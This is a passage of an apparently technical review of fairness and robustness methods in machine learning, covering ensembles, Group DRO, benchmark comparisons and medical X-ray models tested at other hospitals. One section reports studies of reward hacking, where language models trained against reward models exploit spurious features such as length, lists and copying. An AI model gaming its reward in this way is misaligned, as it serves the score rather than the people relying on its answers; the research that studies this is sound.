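Voting did not reliably reduce the gaps. In the mortgage data, the two-stage vote widened the gap even though it lowered the false negative rate for both groups, from 10.1% to 8.0% for Hispanic or Latino applicants and from 9.4% to 5.8% for everyone else. More importantly, once Cooper and colleagues accounted for variation between runs, they found that average error rates were close to equal without any fairness method across nearly all their datasets and types of model. Old Adult was one of two exceptions.

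Withholding predictions leaves the hardest cases to someone else. On Old Adult, the error rate was close to 40% on the cases where the simple vote withheld a prediction, compared with 17% for an average single model on all cases. The vote also withheld predictions for men more often than for women. On COMPAS, it would withhold almost half of the random forests' predictions.

Their results are for new models trained on the COMPAS records, so they do not contradict ProPublica's findings about the commercial score. Agreement among the models also does not rule out wrong labels, since all 101 models can learn the same mistake from the police records.

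### Which groups gain from an ensemble

An ensemble can help the groups for which a single model does worst. In *FAIR-Ensemble* (2023), Ko, D'souza and colleagues trained 20 networks with the same design and training data, varying only the random choices made during training. They tested the networks on two collections of small photos, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, and on the hair-colour task in CelebA. The table shows accuracy for ResNet18, a common type of network.

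| Data and group | One network | 20 networks |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, ten best classes | 92.0% | 94.2% |
| CIFAR-100, ten worst classes | 49.7% | 59.1% |
| TinyImageNet, ten best classes | 84.2% | 86.6% |
| TinyImageNet, ten worst classes | 16.6% | 24.8% |
| CelebA, everyone | 92.0% | 94.0% |
| CelebA, blond men | 9.4% | 21.8% |

The comparison somewhat exaggerates the gain for the worst classes. Ko and colleagues picked those classes by a single network's accuracy, so the selection probably includes some on which that network did poorly by chance. CelebA avoids this problem because its groups do not depend on any network's results. There the ensemble more than doubled the accuracy for blond men but still misclassified nearly four in five of them. Group DRO, which needs group labels, exceeded 85% accuracy for the worst group in the earlier experiments.

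Average accuracy stopped improving after four or five networks, but accuracy on the worst classes kept rising up to 20 networks and then more slowly up to 50. A developer who chose the ensemble's size by average accuracy would therefore use too few networks.

Ko and colleagues attribute the pattern to disagreement between networks. On CIFAR-100, two ResNet18 networks gave different answers for about 40% of the photos in the worst classes and 8% of those in the best. Many of the errors in the worst classes therefore varied from one network to another, so averaging could correct some of them. Most of the disagreement came from the order in which the networks saw the training examples.

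Schweighofer, Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues (2024), in *The Disparate Benefits of Deep Ensembles*, found that ensembles can also widen the gap between demographic groups. They trained ensembles of ten networks on FairFace, a collection of face photos, to predict a person's gender, whether they were at least 40, or whether they were white. They tested these ensembles on FairFace and on UTKFace, a similar collection from other sources. They also trained another set of networks to detect signs of disease in chest X-rays from the CheXpert dataset.

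The clearest case was predicting age on FairFace. The ensemble raised accuracy from 79.4% to 81.6%, but the gap in selection rates between men and women grew from 17.3 to 19.4 percentage points. The gap in true positive rates grew from 15.3 to 17.1 points because the rate rose for men and stayed the same for women. Some other gaps narrowed slightly, and the changes on the X-rays were small.

The two papers conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because Ko and colleagues looked at accuracy within each group, while Schweighofer and colleagues looked at gaps between groups. In the Schweighofer experiments, accuracy rose for both groups in every task, and no group's true positive rate fell significantly. An ensemble can therefore improve worst-group accuracy and still give more of the benefit to a group that was already ahead.

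Both papers also attribute this to disagreement among the networks. The group on which the networks disagree more has more to gain, and this need not be the disadvantaged group. Schweighofer and colleagues tested this by training networks to tell T-shirts from shirts using pairs of small pictures. For one group, the two pictures in each pair were identical. For the other, they showed different items of the same class, so different networks could learn to rely on different pictures. The ensemble raised overall accuracy from 89.4% to 92.4%, but it widened the gap in true positive rates from 8.0 to 13.3 points because the benefit went to the group with two different pictures. When the researchers replaced the second picture with random noise for both groups, the ensemble barely changed the gap.

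This experiment makes the explanation convincing for image networks. *Towards Understanding Fairness and its Composition in Ensemble Machine Learning* (2022) likewise found that fairness in other kinds of ensemble depends on the individual models and on how the developer combines them.

### Separate cut-offs as a repair

Schweighofer and colleagues tried to reduce the gaps by choosing a separate cut-off for each group, which requires knowing each person's group when the decision is made. Averaging makes the predicted probabilities more accurate, so the best cut-off for an ensemble was similar across training runs. For a single network predicting age, any cut-off between 0.2 and 0.8 gave about the same accuracy, and the best one varied widely between runs.

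The researchers chose the cut-offs on a separate set of FairFace photos, allowing a gap of five percentage points. They then applied the cut-offs to new photos from FairFace and UTKFace. The table shows the gap in selection rates between younger and older people, where a group's selection rate is how often the ensemble assigned its members to one of the two classes.

| Task and test data | Gap before | Gap after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
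|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting gender, FairFace | 14.2 points | 5.5 points | 91.3% | 91.1% |
| Predicting gender, UTKFace | 18.1 points | 11.7 points | 92.6% | 92.0% |
| Predicting race, FairFace | 3.6 points | 5.2 points | 88.8% | 88.8% |
| Predicting race, UTKFace | 13.2 points | 14.9 points | 84.3% | 85.6% |

For gender, the repair nearly met its target on FairFace but missed it by almost seven points on UTKFace. For race, the original gap on FairFace was already below the limit, so the method let it grow. The same cut-offs widened a much larger gap on UTKFace. A developer who tested only on FairFace would not have seen that larger gap.

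Even a perfect gender classifier would have a gap in selection rates if the older people in a collection were more often men.

### Reward models that share their mistakes

A reward model scores a language model's answers. Developers usually train it on people's choices between pairs of answers, then use its scores to train the language model or to select the best of several answers. If the reward model gives extra points for a spurious feature such as length, the language model can learn to exploit this, which researchers call reward hacking.

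Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested whether ensembles prevent reward hacking. They pretrained five copies of a language model, changing only the random seed, then fine-tuned each copy with five different seeds to make 25 reward models. These were about equally accurate on ordinary test data. Yet when two reward models from different pretrained copies each chose the best of the same 16 answers, they picked different ones more than half the time.

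They then built ensembles of five reward models and used them to choose among summaries of Reddit posts. They used a larger reward model to compare the chosen summaries with ordinary outputs from the same language model. Summaries chosen by a single reward model scored higher than the ordinary outputs 85.3% of the time, compared with 87.3% for an ensemble with shared pretraining and 90.0% for one with separate pretraining. The larger model was trained on the same human preference data as the smaller models, so it could share their errors. But the ensembles also did better when judged by a separate language model that had not been trained on that data.

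The ensembles still left several kinds of exploitation in place:

- About 8% of the answers in the human data for a chat assistant contained lists, whether people had preferred or rejected them. After training against the ensemble, the share rose to about half.
- Summaries of Reddit posts became twice as long and copied much more from the original.
- When the reward was for factual consistency, news summaries became shorter and left out numbers.

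Training pushed the language model towards answers unlike any in the human data, and all the reward models extrapolated to these answers in the same wrong way.

Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, prove that as an ensemble of reward models grows, training against it approaches training against the average of all the reward models that their training procedure could produce. The models' independent errors vanish at a rate of $1/\sqrt{M}$, where $M$ is the number of models. If the average favours long answers, the language model will still learn to write them.

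Searching harder for a high score also uses up the benefit of an ensemble. Afrin and Shihab show that when a system picks the highest-scoring of $K$ answers, the expected overstatement of its quality is at most

$$\sqrt{2\,s\,\log K},$$

where $s$ is the variance of the ensemble's error. (The result assumes that very large errors are rare, as in a bell curve, and leaves out any constant error for a given question.) With one reward model of variance 1 and 32 answers, the limit is 2.6. Ten models with a correlation of 0.6 reduce it to 2.1, while ten independent models would reduce it to 0.8. If the developer uses the correlated ensemble to choose from about 225 answers instead of 32, the limit returns to 2.6.

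In an experiment on school maths problems, Afrin and Shihab used five scoring models to choose among 32 answers from a weak language model. The ensemble picked a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than single models did, and it overstated the quality of its choices much less. It still chose a correct answer for only 10% of the problems, although about 37% had one available. None of the more elaborate ways of combining the scores clearly beat a plain average.

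Later work has mostly tried to reduce the compute that ensembles need. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes designs in which the reward models share most of one network and differ only in their final layers or in small added sets of weights. It cites one comparison in which the added weights worked better against reward hacking than separate final layers. That fits Eisenstein and colleagues' finding that reward models with more in common make a weaker ensemble.

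Other researchers correct a known spurious feature directly. According to *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025), some methods penalise length or separate it from quality, but they generally handle one feature at a time. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that correcting one feature redirects the language model towards others. It reports that current reward models still respond to length, agreement with the user and writing style. Similarly, in the image experiments, removing one spurious feature left others to determine the answer.

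### Ensembles built to use different features

If ordinary training leads every model to the same spurious feature, a developer can try to make the models learn different features. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) first tried this on images that each combine a handwritten digit with a photo. Networks usually learn the digit, which is simpler, and neglect the photo. Restricting the directions in which the network's weights could change overcame this tendency without task-specific assumptions.

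The method stopped working on harder tasks and larger networks. Another approach, penalising models for being too similar, did not appear to help language models despite many variations. Training only on difficult examples also did not solve the problem, because the models either found the same solutions as an ordinary ensemble or picked up spurious features.

Even with a successful method, the developer would still have to choose which models to use. In the linear example, suppose one model uses only the core feature, with its best weight of 0.5, and another uses only the spurious feature, with its best weight of 0.8. Their average has weights of 0.25 and 0.4. After the spurious feature changes sign, the average predicts −0.15 for a case with $y = 1$. That is better than the −0.5 from plain training, but it still has the wrong sign, whereas the core model alone predicts 0.5.

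The benefit therefore comes mainly from selecting the right model, not from averaging. The spurious model has a lower mean squared error on ordinary test data (0.2 compared with 0.5), so the developer needs outside information to choose correctly, as with targeted noise and augmentation.

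## Benchmark comparisons of many methods under equal conditions

Researchers who propose a method usually tune it carefully and compare it with plain training, which they may have tuned much less. Part of a published gain can therefore come from the extra tuning. Large comparisons try to remove this difference by giving every method the same data, the same number of attempts to find good settings, and the same rule for choosing among them. Under these conditions, most gains shrink and some disappear.

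### Waterbirds and Group DRO

*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) introduced the Waterbirds benchmark and the form of Group DRO that many later papers use for comparison. The training set has 3,498 landbirds on land, 1,057 waterbirds on water, 184 landbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land. A model that used only the background would classify about 95% of these photos correctly but would misclassify every photo in the two smallest groups.

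Instead of the average loss, Group DRO minimises the loss of whichever group has the highest:

$$\min_\theta \max_g L_g(\theta),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights and $L_g$ is the average loss in group $g$.

The algorithm keeps an importance $q_g$ for each group, and these add up to 1. At each step it draws an example from one group, multiplies that group's importance by $e^{\eta \times \text{loss}}$, where $\eta$ is a step size, and rescales all the importances so that they add up to 1 again. It then adjusts the model in proportion to the group's importance.

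Suppose all four groups start with an importance of 25%, $\eta$ is 0.1, and the loss is 2 for waterbirds on land and 0.1 for each of the other groups. If the losses stayed the same, ten updates per group would raise the importance of waterbirds on land to 69%. In practice, the loss on that group falls as the model improves, and another group may then have the highest loss.

With the usual settings, Group DRO helped little on two of the three datasets tested. Large networks can memorise their training data, and both plain training and Group DRO reached at least 99% accuracy on every training group. Once every group's loss is close to zero, Group DRO has hardly any difference between groups to act on. On the hair-colour task in CelebA, both methods had a worst-group test accuracy of 41.1%.

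Group DRO needed strong regularisation, which limits how closely the network can fit the training data. Sagawa and colleagues either stopped training early or greatly increased the penalty on large weights, by a factor of 10,000 on Waterbirds. The stronger penalty raised Group DRO's worst-group accuracy to 86.7% on CelebA, and from 76.9% to 84.6% on Waterbirds. But it lowered plain training's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 60.0% to 21.3%, because a network that can't fit every photo gets the lowest average loss by fitting the large groups. Comparing the methods only at this setting would make Group DRO look 63 points better, whereas the difference was 28 points when Sagawa and colleagues chose the best settings for each method.

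They also found that small groups lose more accuracy between training and testing. To compensate, they added $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $n_g$ is the group's size and $C$ is a tuned constant. This term is about eight times as large for waterbirds on land as for landbirds on land. Adding it raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5%.

Group DRO doesn't need group labels when the model is in use, but it needs one for every training example.

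### The same tuning for every method

In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) tested seven methods on each dataset, trying 50 random combinations of settings per method and running each combination five times. They chose the settings by worst-group accuracy on a validation set with group labels.

They used Waterbirds, CelebA and two text datasets, MultiNLI and CivilComments. The MultiNLI task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and words such as "never" are a spurious sign of contradiction. The CivilComments task is to detect toxic online comments, and the groups depend on whether a comment mentions identities such as religion or race. The table compares their worst-group accuracies with the best ones from 2019.

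| Dataset | Plain, 2019 | Group DRO, 2019 | Plain, 2021 | Group DRO, 2021 | Group subsampling, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7% | 91.4% | 85.5% | 87.1% | 89.1% |
| CelebA | 47.8% | 88.9% | 79.7% | 86.9% | 85.6% |
| MultiNLI | 66.4% | 77.7% | 67.6% | 78.0% | 68.9% |
| CivilComments | not tested | not tested | 61.3% | 69.9% | 71.8% |

Group DRO's lead over plain training fell from 28 points to less than 2 on Waterbirds, and from 41 points to 7 on CelebA, mostly because plain training did better. The most likely reason for that improvement is that Idrissi and colleagues tuned more settings. In 2019 the final search for plain training covered the weight penalty and the length of training, while theirs also varied the learning rate and the batch size (the number of examples per training step). Their best setting for plain training on Waterbirds used batches of only four photos.

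Group subsampling randomly discards examples until every group is the same size as the smallest. On Waterbirds this leaves 224 of the 4,795 photos, yet it gave the best result of the seven methods. Idrissi and colleagues conclude that either the tasks are too easy or the reweighting methods make poor use of the data that subsampling discards.

Subsampling worked less well on MultiNLI, where it keeps only about 9,000 of 206,000 sentence pairs. The negation words appear in only about 7% of the pairs, so a model has to learn other features even without balancing. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that the lost data cancelled out the benefit of balancing. Group DRO still performed clearly better on this dataset.

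Results for plain training on Waterbirds vary widely between papers. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues reported a worst-group accuracy of 44.9%, Seo and colleagues 52.3% and Alavi 74.1%, compared with 85.5% here. Some of this variation arises because the researchers used different networks and only some had group labels when choosing settings. Still, a method that gains ten points over its own paper's baseline may do worse than plain training in another paper.

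### How the selection rule changes the ranking

Idrissi and colleagues also selected the same models by average accuracy, as a developer without group labels would have to. The table shows worst-group accuracy averaged over the four datasets.

| Method | Chosen by worst-group accuracy | Chosen by average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | 80.5% | 65.6% |
| Group subsampling | 78.8% | 68.4% |
| Group reweighting | 78.4% | 61.2% |
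| Class reweighting | 76.2% | 63.1% |
| Just Train Twice | 74.1% | 54.4% |
| Plain training | 73.5% | 57.9% |
| Class subsampling | 69.6% | 45.2% |

Group DRO ranks first under one selection rule and group subsampling under the other. Just Train Twice drops from slightly above plain training to below it. The selection rule matters more than the method, since plain training selected by worst-group accuracy beats every other method selected by average accuracy.

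Average accuracy is a poor guide because small groups barely affect it. Blond men make up less than 1% of the CelebA training photos. In a validation set with the same proportions, a drop from 80% to 40% accuracy on blond men would lower average accuracy by about a third of a percentage point.

Developers without group labels can decide when to stop training by tracking accuracy on the worst *class*, such as blond or not blond, which requires only the ordinary labels. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, compared this rule with others on six datasets. Stopping at the highest worst-class accuracy gave a worst-group accuracy 1.8 points below that of the best possible stopping point, while stopping at the highest overall accuracy gave one 15.0 points below.

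### Testing on new domains

Choosing settings is harder still when the test data come from a different source, or domain. In *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) compared nine algorithms, including plain training, on seven image datasets. One dataset contains photos, paintings, cartoons and sketches, and they trained networks on three of these kinds of picture and tested them on the fourth. They tried 20 random combinations of settings for each algorithm on each test domain and repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total.

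When the researchers chose settings using data from the training domains, plain training averaged 67.0% accuracy. The best algorithm, CORAL, which trains the network to produce similar internal features across domains, averaged 67.2%. Group DRO, using the domains as groups, averaged 65.5%. The researchers also tried two other ways of choosing settings, and no algorithm beat plain training by more than one percentage point on average under any of the three rules.

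On four of the datasets, plain training also beat the best published results Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had found. They attribute this to a larger network, careful tuning and strong data augmentation, and note that some competing methods might improve with them too. Every algorithm used random crops, flips and colour changes, except on the two datasets of handwritten digits. The comparison therefore shows that the more elaborate algorithms added little, but it does not show that augmentation is useless, since plain training used it too.

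Invariant risk minimisation can appear to succeed because of how its settings are chosen. On coloured digits, it reached 70.2% accuracy, compared with 58.5% for plain training, when the researchers chose the settings using data from the test domain. When they used data from the training domains instead, the figures were 51.8% and 52.0%. A developer preparing a model for a new domain would not have the test-domain data needed to get the gain.

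### Gains for some kinds of shift

Yang and colleagues tested 20 methods on 12 datasets of images, text and medical records, training more than 10,000 models. In their hardest setting, the methods had no group labels for training or for choosing settings, so Group DRO and similar methods used classes as their groups. The table shows worst-group accuracy for a few methods, on average and on three of the datasets. CheXpert is a collection of chest X-rays, and NICO++ has photos of 60 kinds of objects in different contexts.

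| Method | Average, 12 datasets | Waterbirds | CheXpert | NICO++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 59.9% | 69.1% | 41.7% | 35.0% |
| Mixup | 60.0% | 77.5% | 37.4% | 30.0% |
| Group DRO, by class | 64.5% | 73.1% | 74.7% | 31.1% |
| DFR | 66.2% | 89.0% | 75.8% | 38.0% |

Mixup, a form of data augmentation, blends random pairs of training examples and their labels. Its gains and losses cancel out over all 12 datasets, but a paper that tested it only on Waterbirds would report a gain of more than eight points.

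Deep feature reweighting (DFR) keeps the internal features of a plainly trained network and retrains only the last layer on balanced data. It had the highest average, but its whole advantage came from four datasets: Waterbirds, CelebA, CheXpert and another collection of chest X-rays. On the other eight, it averaged about half a point worse than plain training.

Yang and colleagues attribute this pattern to the type of shift in each dataset. Balancing the classes while training the last layer raised worst-group accuracy by 8.1 points where the main problem was a spurious feature, and by 11.9 points where one class was much rarer than another. This made no difference where some kinds of example were rare within every class, although balancing the data while the network learned its internal features added 1.1 points there. Neither approach helped when the test set contained groups missing from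 the training data. A method that does well on Waterbirds may therefore not help a population the developer never sampled.

On several datasets, models with higher worst-group accuracy also tended to have lower precision for the class where precision was lowest. For example, a model that catches more cases of a rare disease by flagging more people usually raises more false alarms too.

Larger and more varied pretraining data consistently improved worst-group accuracy on images. Using such data may help a developer more than switching between training methods that score within a few points of each other.

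### Medical images

Zong, Yang and Hospedales (2022), in *MEDFAIR*, compared plain training with ten other algorithms on ten medical datasets, including X-rays, skin photos and brain scans. They trained more than 7,000 models. Under plain training, they found performance gaps between groups defined by age, sex, race or skin type in most of the datasets.

They measured performance mainly by AUC, the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen patient with the disease a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. For each combination of dataset and group type, they ranked the algorithms by overall AUC, by AUC for the worst group, and by the gap between the best and worst groups. No algorithm was significantly better than plain training on any of the three. The same was true on data from another source, where some algorithms that had ranked above plain training on the original source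 ranked below it.

The algorithms may still have an effect that the test couldn't detect. With 11 algorithms and 20 combinations of dataset and group type, an algorithm's average rank would have to be about 3.4 places better than plain training's to count as significant. Some datasets are also tiny, and one has only 110 scans. SWAD, which averages a network's weights over many points in training, ranked first for overall and worst-group AUC on both familiar and new sources, so it may have a modest benefit.

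Zong and colleagues significantly improved worst-group AUC by changing how they chose among plainly trained models. Instead of choosing by overall performance, they chose by the AUC of the worst group, considering only models where no group could gain without another losing. They found no significant loss in overall AUC.

These findings seem to conflict with the gain of more than 30 points that Yang and colleagues found on CheXpert, most likely because the two teams measured different things. Accuracy depends on the cut-off that turns a score into a yes or no, and balancing the classes has much the same effect as moving that cut-off. AUC depends only on the order of the scores. If a model ranks patients well but gives nearly all of them low scores, balancing can greatly improve its worst-group accuracy while barely changing its AUC. In that case, a developer could get much of the gain by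 choosing a better cut-off.

Zong and colleagues suggest that many algorithms fail because each targets a single cause of bias. Resampling, for instance, addresses a shortage of examples from one group, but a medical dataset may also contain spurious features and labels that are less accurate for some groups.

### Whether the benchmarks measure the same thing

A fair comparison is useful only if the benchmark tests the intended ability. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) compared how methods scored on different benchmarks, using results published by Yang and colleagues. Scores on Waterbirds were only mildly correlated with scores on CelebA and were negatively correlated with scores on NICO++. DFR, the best method on Waterbirds, was the second worst on NICO++.

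In the results without group labels, however, DFR came first on both, so the disagreement between benchmarks depends partly on what information the methods receive. Chance may also contribute, since repeated runs of the same method on NICO++ varied by up to four points.

Bell and colleagues propose three requirements for a benchmark of this kind:

- Plain training should do clearly worse on some groups than on others.
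- Different methods should get different scores.
- The benchmark should rank methods in much the same way as other benchmarks with a similar problem.

To judge which benchmarks are similar, the researchers trained one model normally and another with group reweighting, then compared the probabilities the two models gave to the correct answers in the worst group. The logarithm of the ratio of these probabilities, $K$, is high when reweighting helps a lot, which suggests that a spurious feature causes much of the difficulty. $K$ is 2.39 for CelebA, 1.32 for Waterbirds, −0.15 for MultiNLI and −0.47 for NICO++. As a check, the researchers made a version of Waterbirds with city and country backgrounds, and its $K$ was also 1.32.

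ImageNetBG, a test of how models respond to changed backgrounds, met none of the three requirements. MultiNLI met the first two but not the third, so the dataset on which Group DRO kept its clearest lead may be testing something other than reliance on a spurious feature. That lead may be real, but it is a poor reason to expect the same result on a problem like Waterbirds.

Bell and colleagues advise developers to calculate $K$ for their own data and trust the benchmark with the closest value. This is more sensible than averaging over benchmarks that disagree, but it requires group labels, and errors in those labels make $K$ less reliable. The third requirement is also limited, because benchmarks can agree with one another and still have little in common with the conditions in which a model will be used.

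Newer benchmarks try to include more natural shifts. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Face4FairShifts*, point out that researchers often create "domains" by splitting a single dataset, for example by treating each racial group in a set of face photos as a domain. Their benchmark contains 100,000 faces from photos, art, cartoons and sketches, and the links between demographic traits and other labels also differ across these four domains. This makes the test harder, but not necessarily closer to real use. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had already objected to tests of this sort, arguing that anyone who needed to classify cartoons would collect and label some.

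Comparisons under equal conditions are good evidence of which method is better. If group subsampling matches a more complicated method with the same data and tuning, the complicated method needs some other advantage to justify using it. These comparisons are much weaker evidence of how well either method will work once deployed. In a benchmark, the researchers know the groups in advance, treat the labels as correct and test on a fixed dataset. An organization that deploys a model may encounter groups nobody recorded, and its staff may check only the cases the model flags.

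### Rechecking fairness practices on altered data

Another way to test a fairness method is to change the dataset slightly and see whether the method still helps. Monjezi, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of Fairness Practices*, do this with causal graphs, diagrams whose arrows show which variables influence others. Data alone often don't determine an arrow's direction. In the Adult census records, for instance, the arrow between gender and occupation could point either way.

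For each way of settling the open arrows, the researchers fit 1,000 versions of the graph with slightly different strengths of influence. They generate artificial records from these graphs and discard any that are too far from the real data. They train models on the resulting datasets, apply a fairness practice, and search for two similar datasets on which the practice has different effects. They measure unfairness as the gap in true positive rates between groups.

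One comparison covered two methods that adjust a trained model's outputs. The first sets a separate cut-off for each group, and the second is designed to reduce differences in error rates while keeping the scores calibrated. Across 15 combinations of five datasets and three learning algorithms, separate cut-offs gave consistent results in five and the calibrated method in two. For logistic regression on the Adult data, separate cut-offs widened the gap by 27 percentage points on one artificial dataset and narrowed it by 10 points on a similar one.

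A method that has almost no effect can easily pass the consistency test. On a dataset of student grades, separate cut-offs passed with all three learning algorithms, but they never changed the gap by more than three points in either direction.

The test does not contradict Asiaee and Aryan's proof that equalised odds can survive a change in the share of positive cases. Their proof concerns a fixed model and decision rule, whereas Monjezi and colleagues train a new model on each altered dataset. The test therefore more closely matches the situation of a developer who reads that a practice worked on one dataset and wants to use it on another.

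Monjezi and colleagues also tried removing features, such as gender, before training. This changed the gap by at most nine points on the original datasets, much less than on some of the generated ones. They conclude that testing on a single dataset makes a practice look more reliable than it is. That is probably right, but a search for the most extreme pair among thousands of graphs is bound to find more variation than one ordinary dataset would show. The search can disprove a claim that a practice always helps, but it doesn't show how often the practice fails. The generated data also depend on simple models of how the variables are related and on the assumption that no unrecorded variable influences them. That assumption would be hard to defend for income, grades or reoffending.

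## Medical models tested at other hospitals

Researchers can train and correct a model on one hospital's records, then measure its accuracy and the gaps between groups on another hospital's. This test is closer to deployment than most benchmarks because the second hospital may have different scanners, patients and habits of recording a diagnosis. The test is still retrospective. The patients have already been treated, so it can't show how doctors would use the model or whether patients would be better off.

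Medical images contain strong traces of the hospital that took them. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that models could tell public X-ray collections apart almost perfectly. Models that did well on the collection they were trained on did much worse on others, whatever the network design.

### Demographic information inside X-ray models

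In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained 3,456 models on chest X-rays from a Boston hospital. They trained each model to detect one of four things: fluid around the lungs, a collapsed lung, an enlarged heart, or the absence of any finding. For each task, they tried six training methods and balanced for age, sex, race, or sex and race together. They then tested the models on five other X-ray collections, two from Maryland and one each from California, Spain and Vietnam.

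The study measured fairness by underdiagnosis, because a missed illness can delay treatment. For the three diseases, this is the share of ill patients the model misses. For "no finding", it is the false positive rate, which is the share of ill patients the model wrongly labels as having nothing wrong.

To measure how much demographic information a model contained, the researchers froze the trained network and took the internal features that feed into its diagnosis. They then trained a simple classifier to predict the patient's age group, sex or race using only those features. The classifier did well, although the networks had been trained only to diagnose disease. Models whose features better predicted a patient's group also tended to have larger gaps between groups. The correlations they highlight range from 0.59 (collapsed lung, by sex) to 0.82 (no finding, by age).

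A correlation like this doesn't prove that the models used the information. A network that has learned less about X-rays in general might reveal less about age and also have smaller gaps. Yang and colleagues excluded models with an AUC below 0.7, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

The corrections worked on the Boston data. With plain training, the model's miss rate for enlarged hearts differed by 20 percentage points between patients aged 18–40 and those aged 80–100. Group DRO and DANN both closed this gap at a similar AUC. DANN trains a second network to predict the patient's group from the main network's internal features, and trains the main network to make those predictions fail.

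The corrections involved a trade-off with calibration. On the "no finding" task, models with smaller gaps in error rates had larger gaps in calibration, with a correlation of −0.85 for age, as Kleinberg and colleagues' theorem predicts. Models with smaller gaps in error rates also had lower F1 scores.

### What happened to the gaps elsewhere

Models that were more accurate in Boston were also more accurate elsewhere, but fairness was much less predictable. Yang and colleagues compared each model's fairness gap in Boston with its gap on the other collections, for 16 combinations of task and demographic attribute. In five combinations the correlation was negative, so models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere. In three more it was positive but below 0.5.

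In the other eight combinations, a fairer model in Boston was usually fairer elsewhere too. The correlation between fairness in Boston and fairness elsewhere was 0.98 for fluid around the lungs by age, and −0.50 for a collapsed lung by sex and race. A developer with only the Boston data couldn't have known whether a fairer model there would also be fairer elsewhere.

The gap at a new hospital depends on how much each group's error rate changes:

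$$\text{new gap} = \text{old gap} + \text{change for group 1} - \text{change for group 2}.$$

In one example, a model trained in the standard way had almost no gap between men and women in California. In Boston, its false "no finding" rate rose by 3.9 points for women and 0.8 points for men, which produced a gap of 3.2 points. A correction that only equalises the error rates at the original site does not address how each group's rate changes at the new one.

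Yang and colleagues then compared eight rules for choosing a model using only data from the original hospital. They considered only models whose AUC was within 5% of the best model trained the standard way, and tested the rules across 42 combinations of external dataset, task and attribute. Choosing the model whose features contained the least information about a patient's group gave smaller fairness gaps at other hospitals than choosing the model with the smallest gap at the original hospital. DANN did best among the training methods.

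This rule is promising, but the evidence for it is weaker than the reported p-value of about $10^{-94}$ suggests. Forty-two results are too few to produce a value that small. The researchers resampled the results 1,000 times and appear to have run the test on the resampled averages. If so, resampling more times would have made the p-value even smaller without any new data.

They also studied skin and eye images, but only on data from the same source as the training set. The gaps by age and sex were below two points for skin images. For retinopathy, a disease of the retina, the share of missed cases differed by 43 points between age groups. Corrections could also narrow gaps for skin and eye images with little loss in performance, but the evidence about other hospitals comes only from chest X-rays.

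### Whether to remove all demographic information

Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* that removing all demographic information from a model is the wrong goal when disease rates differ between groups. If the model's internal features have the same distribution in every group, the model must flag every group at the same rate. Suppose a disease affects 10% of one group and 30% of another, and the model flags 20% of each. It must then wrongly flag at least 10% of the first group and miss the disease in at least 10% of the second.

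A less drastic goal is to make the features look the same across groups separately for patients with the disease and patients without it. This allows groups to be flagged at different rates and implies equalised odds. Parikh and colleagues compared the two goals after removing half of the positive cases from the group that had fewer of them (women, in the X-ray data).

| Data | Measure | Plain training | Same features across groups | Same features given the true answer |
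|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch census records | AUC | 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.89 |
| | Equalised odds gap | 0.05 | 0.31 | 0.03 |
| X-rays, fluid in the lungs | AUC | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| | Equalised odds gap | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| X-rays, enlarged heart | AUC | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| | Equalised odds gap | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

On the census records, pursuing the first goal did serious damage, as the theory predicts. On the X-rays, it roughly halved the gap, but it did not remove all the information about a patient's sex. A classifier could still predict sex from the features with an AUC of 0.62 to 0.64, down from 0.98. Parikh and colleagues suggest that earlier studies found a benefit because their methods also failed to remove all the information.

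That would explain why DANN helped in the hospital study. An ordinarily trained model may encode much more about a patient's group than the diagnosis requires, so removing some of that information helps, but removing all of it would also remove medical information. The second goal is better in theory, but DANN, which is designed for the first, had smaller gaps at other hospitals than the corresponding method for the second. Parikh and colleagues did not test their models at another hospital. Training for either goal also made calibration less equal between the sexes.

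### Locating the part of the data that has shifted

If a model becomes unfair at a new hospital, a developer needs to know what changed. *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings* (Schrouff, Harris and colleagues, 2022) presents tests for identifying the change and applies them to two cases.

The first model identifies skin conditions from photos. The researchers trained it on 12,024 cases from 17 clinics in two US states and tested it on 1,843 cases from Colombia. They counted an answer as correct if the right condition was among the model's top three. On US patients, accuracy differed by 1.05 percentage points between the best and worst age groups, so the model looked fair. In Colombia the difference was 12.86 points.

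The tests start from a causal diagram in which age and sex influence which conditions people have, and all three influence the photos. Each test checks whether a variable in the diagram still depends on the hospital once the variables that influence it are held fixed. If it doesn't, that variable is conditionally independent of the hospital.

Suppose a condition affects 5% of younger patients and 20% of older ones in both countries (the numbers are invented). If 70% of the US patients and 50% of the Colombian ones are young, the overall rates are 9.5% and 12.5%. Disease seems to have shifted, but only the age mix has. To separate the two, Schrouff and colleagues take these steps:

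1. Train a classifier to guess from age and sex alone which country a patient came from.
2. Use its predictions to weight the patients so that both countries have the same mix of ages and sexes.
3. Compare the weighted disease rates, repeating this on random resamples to allow for chance.

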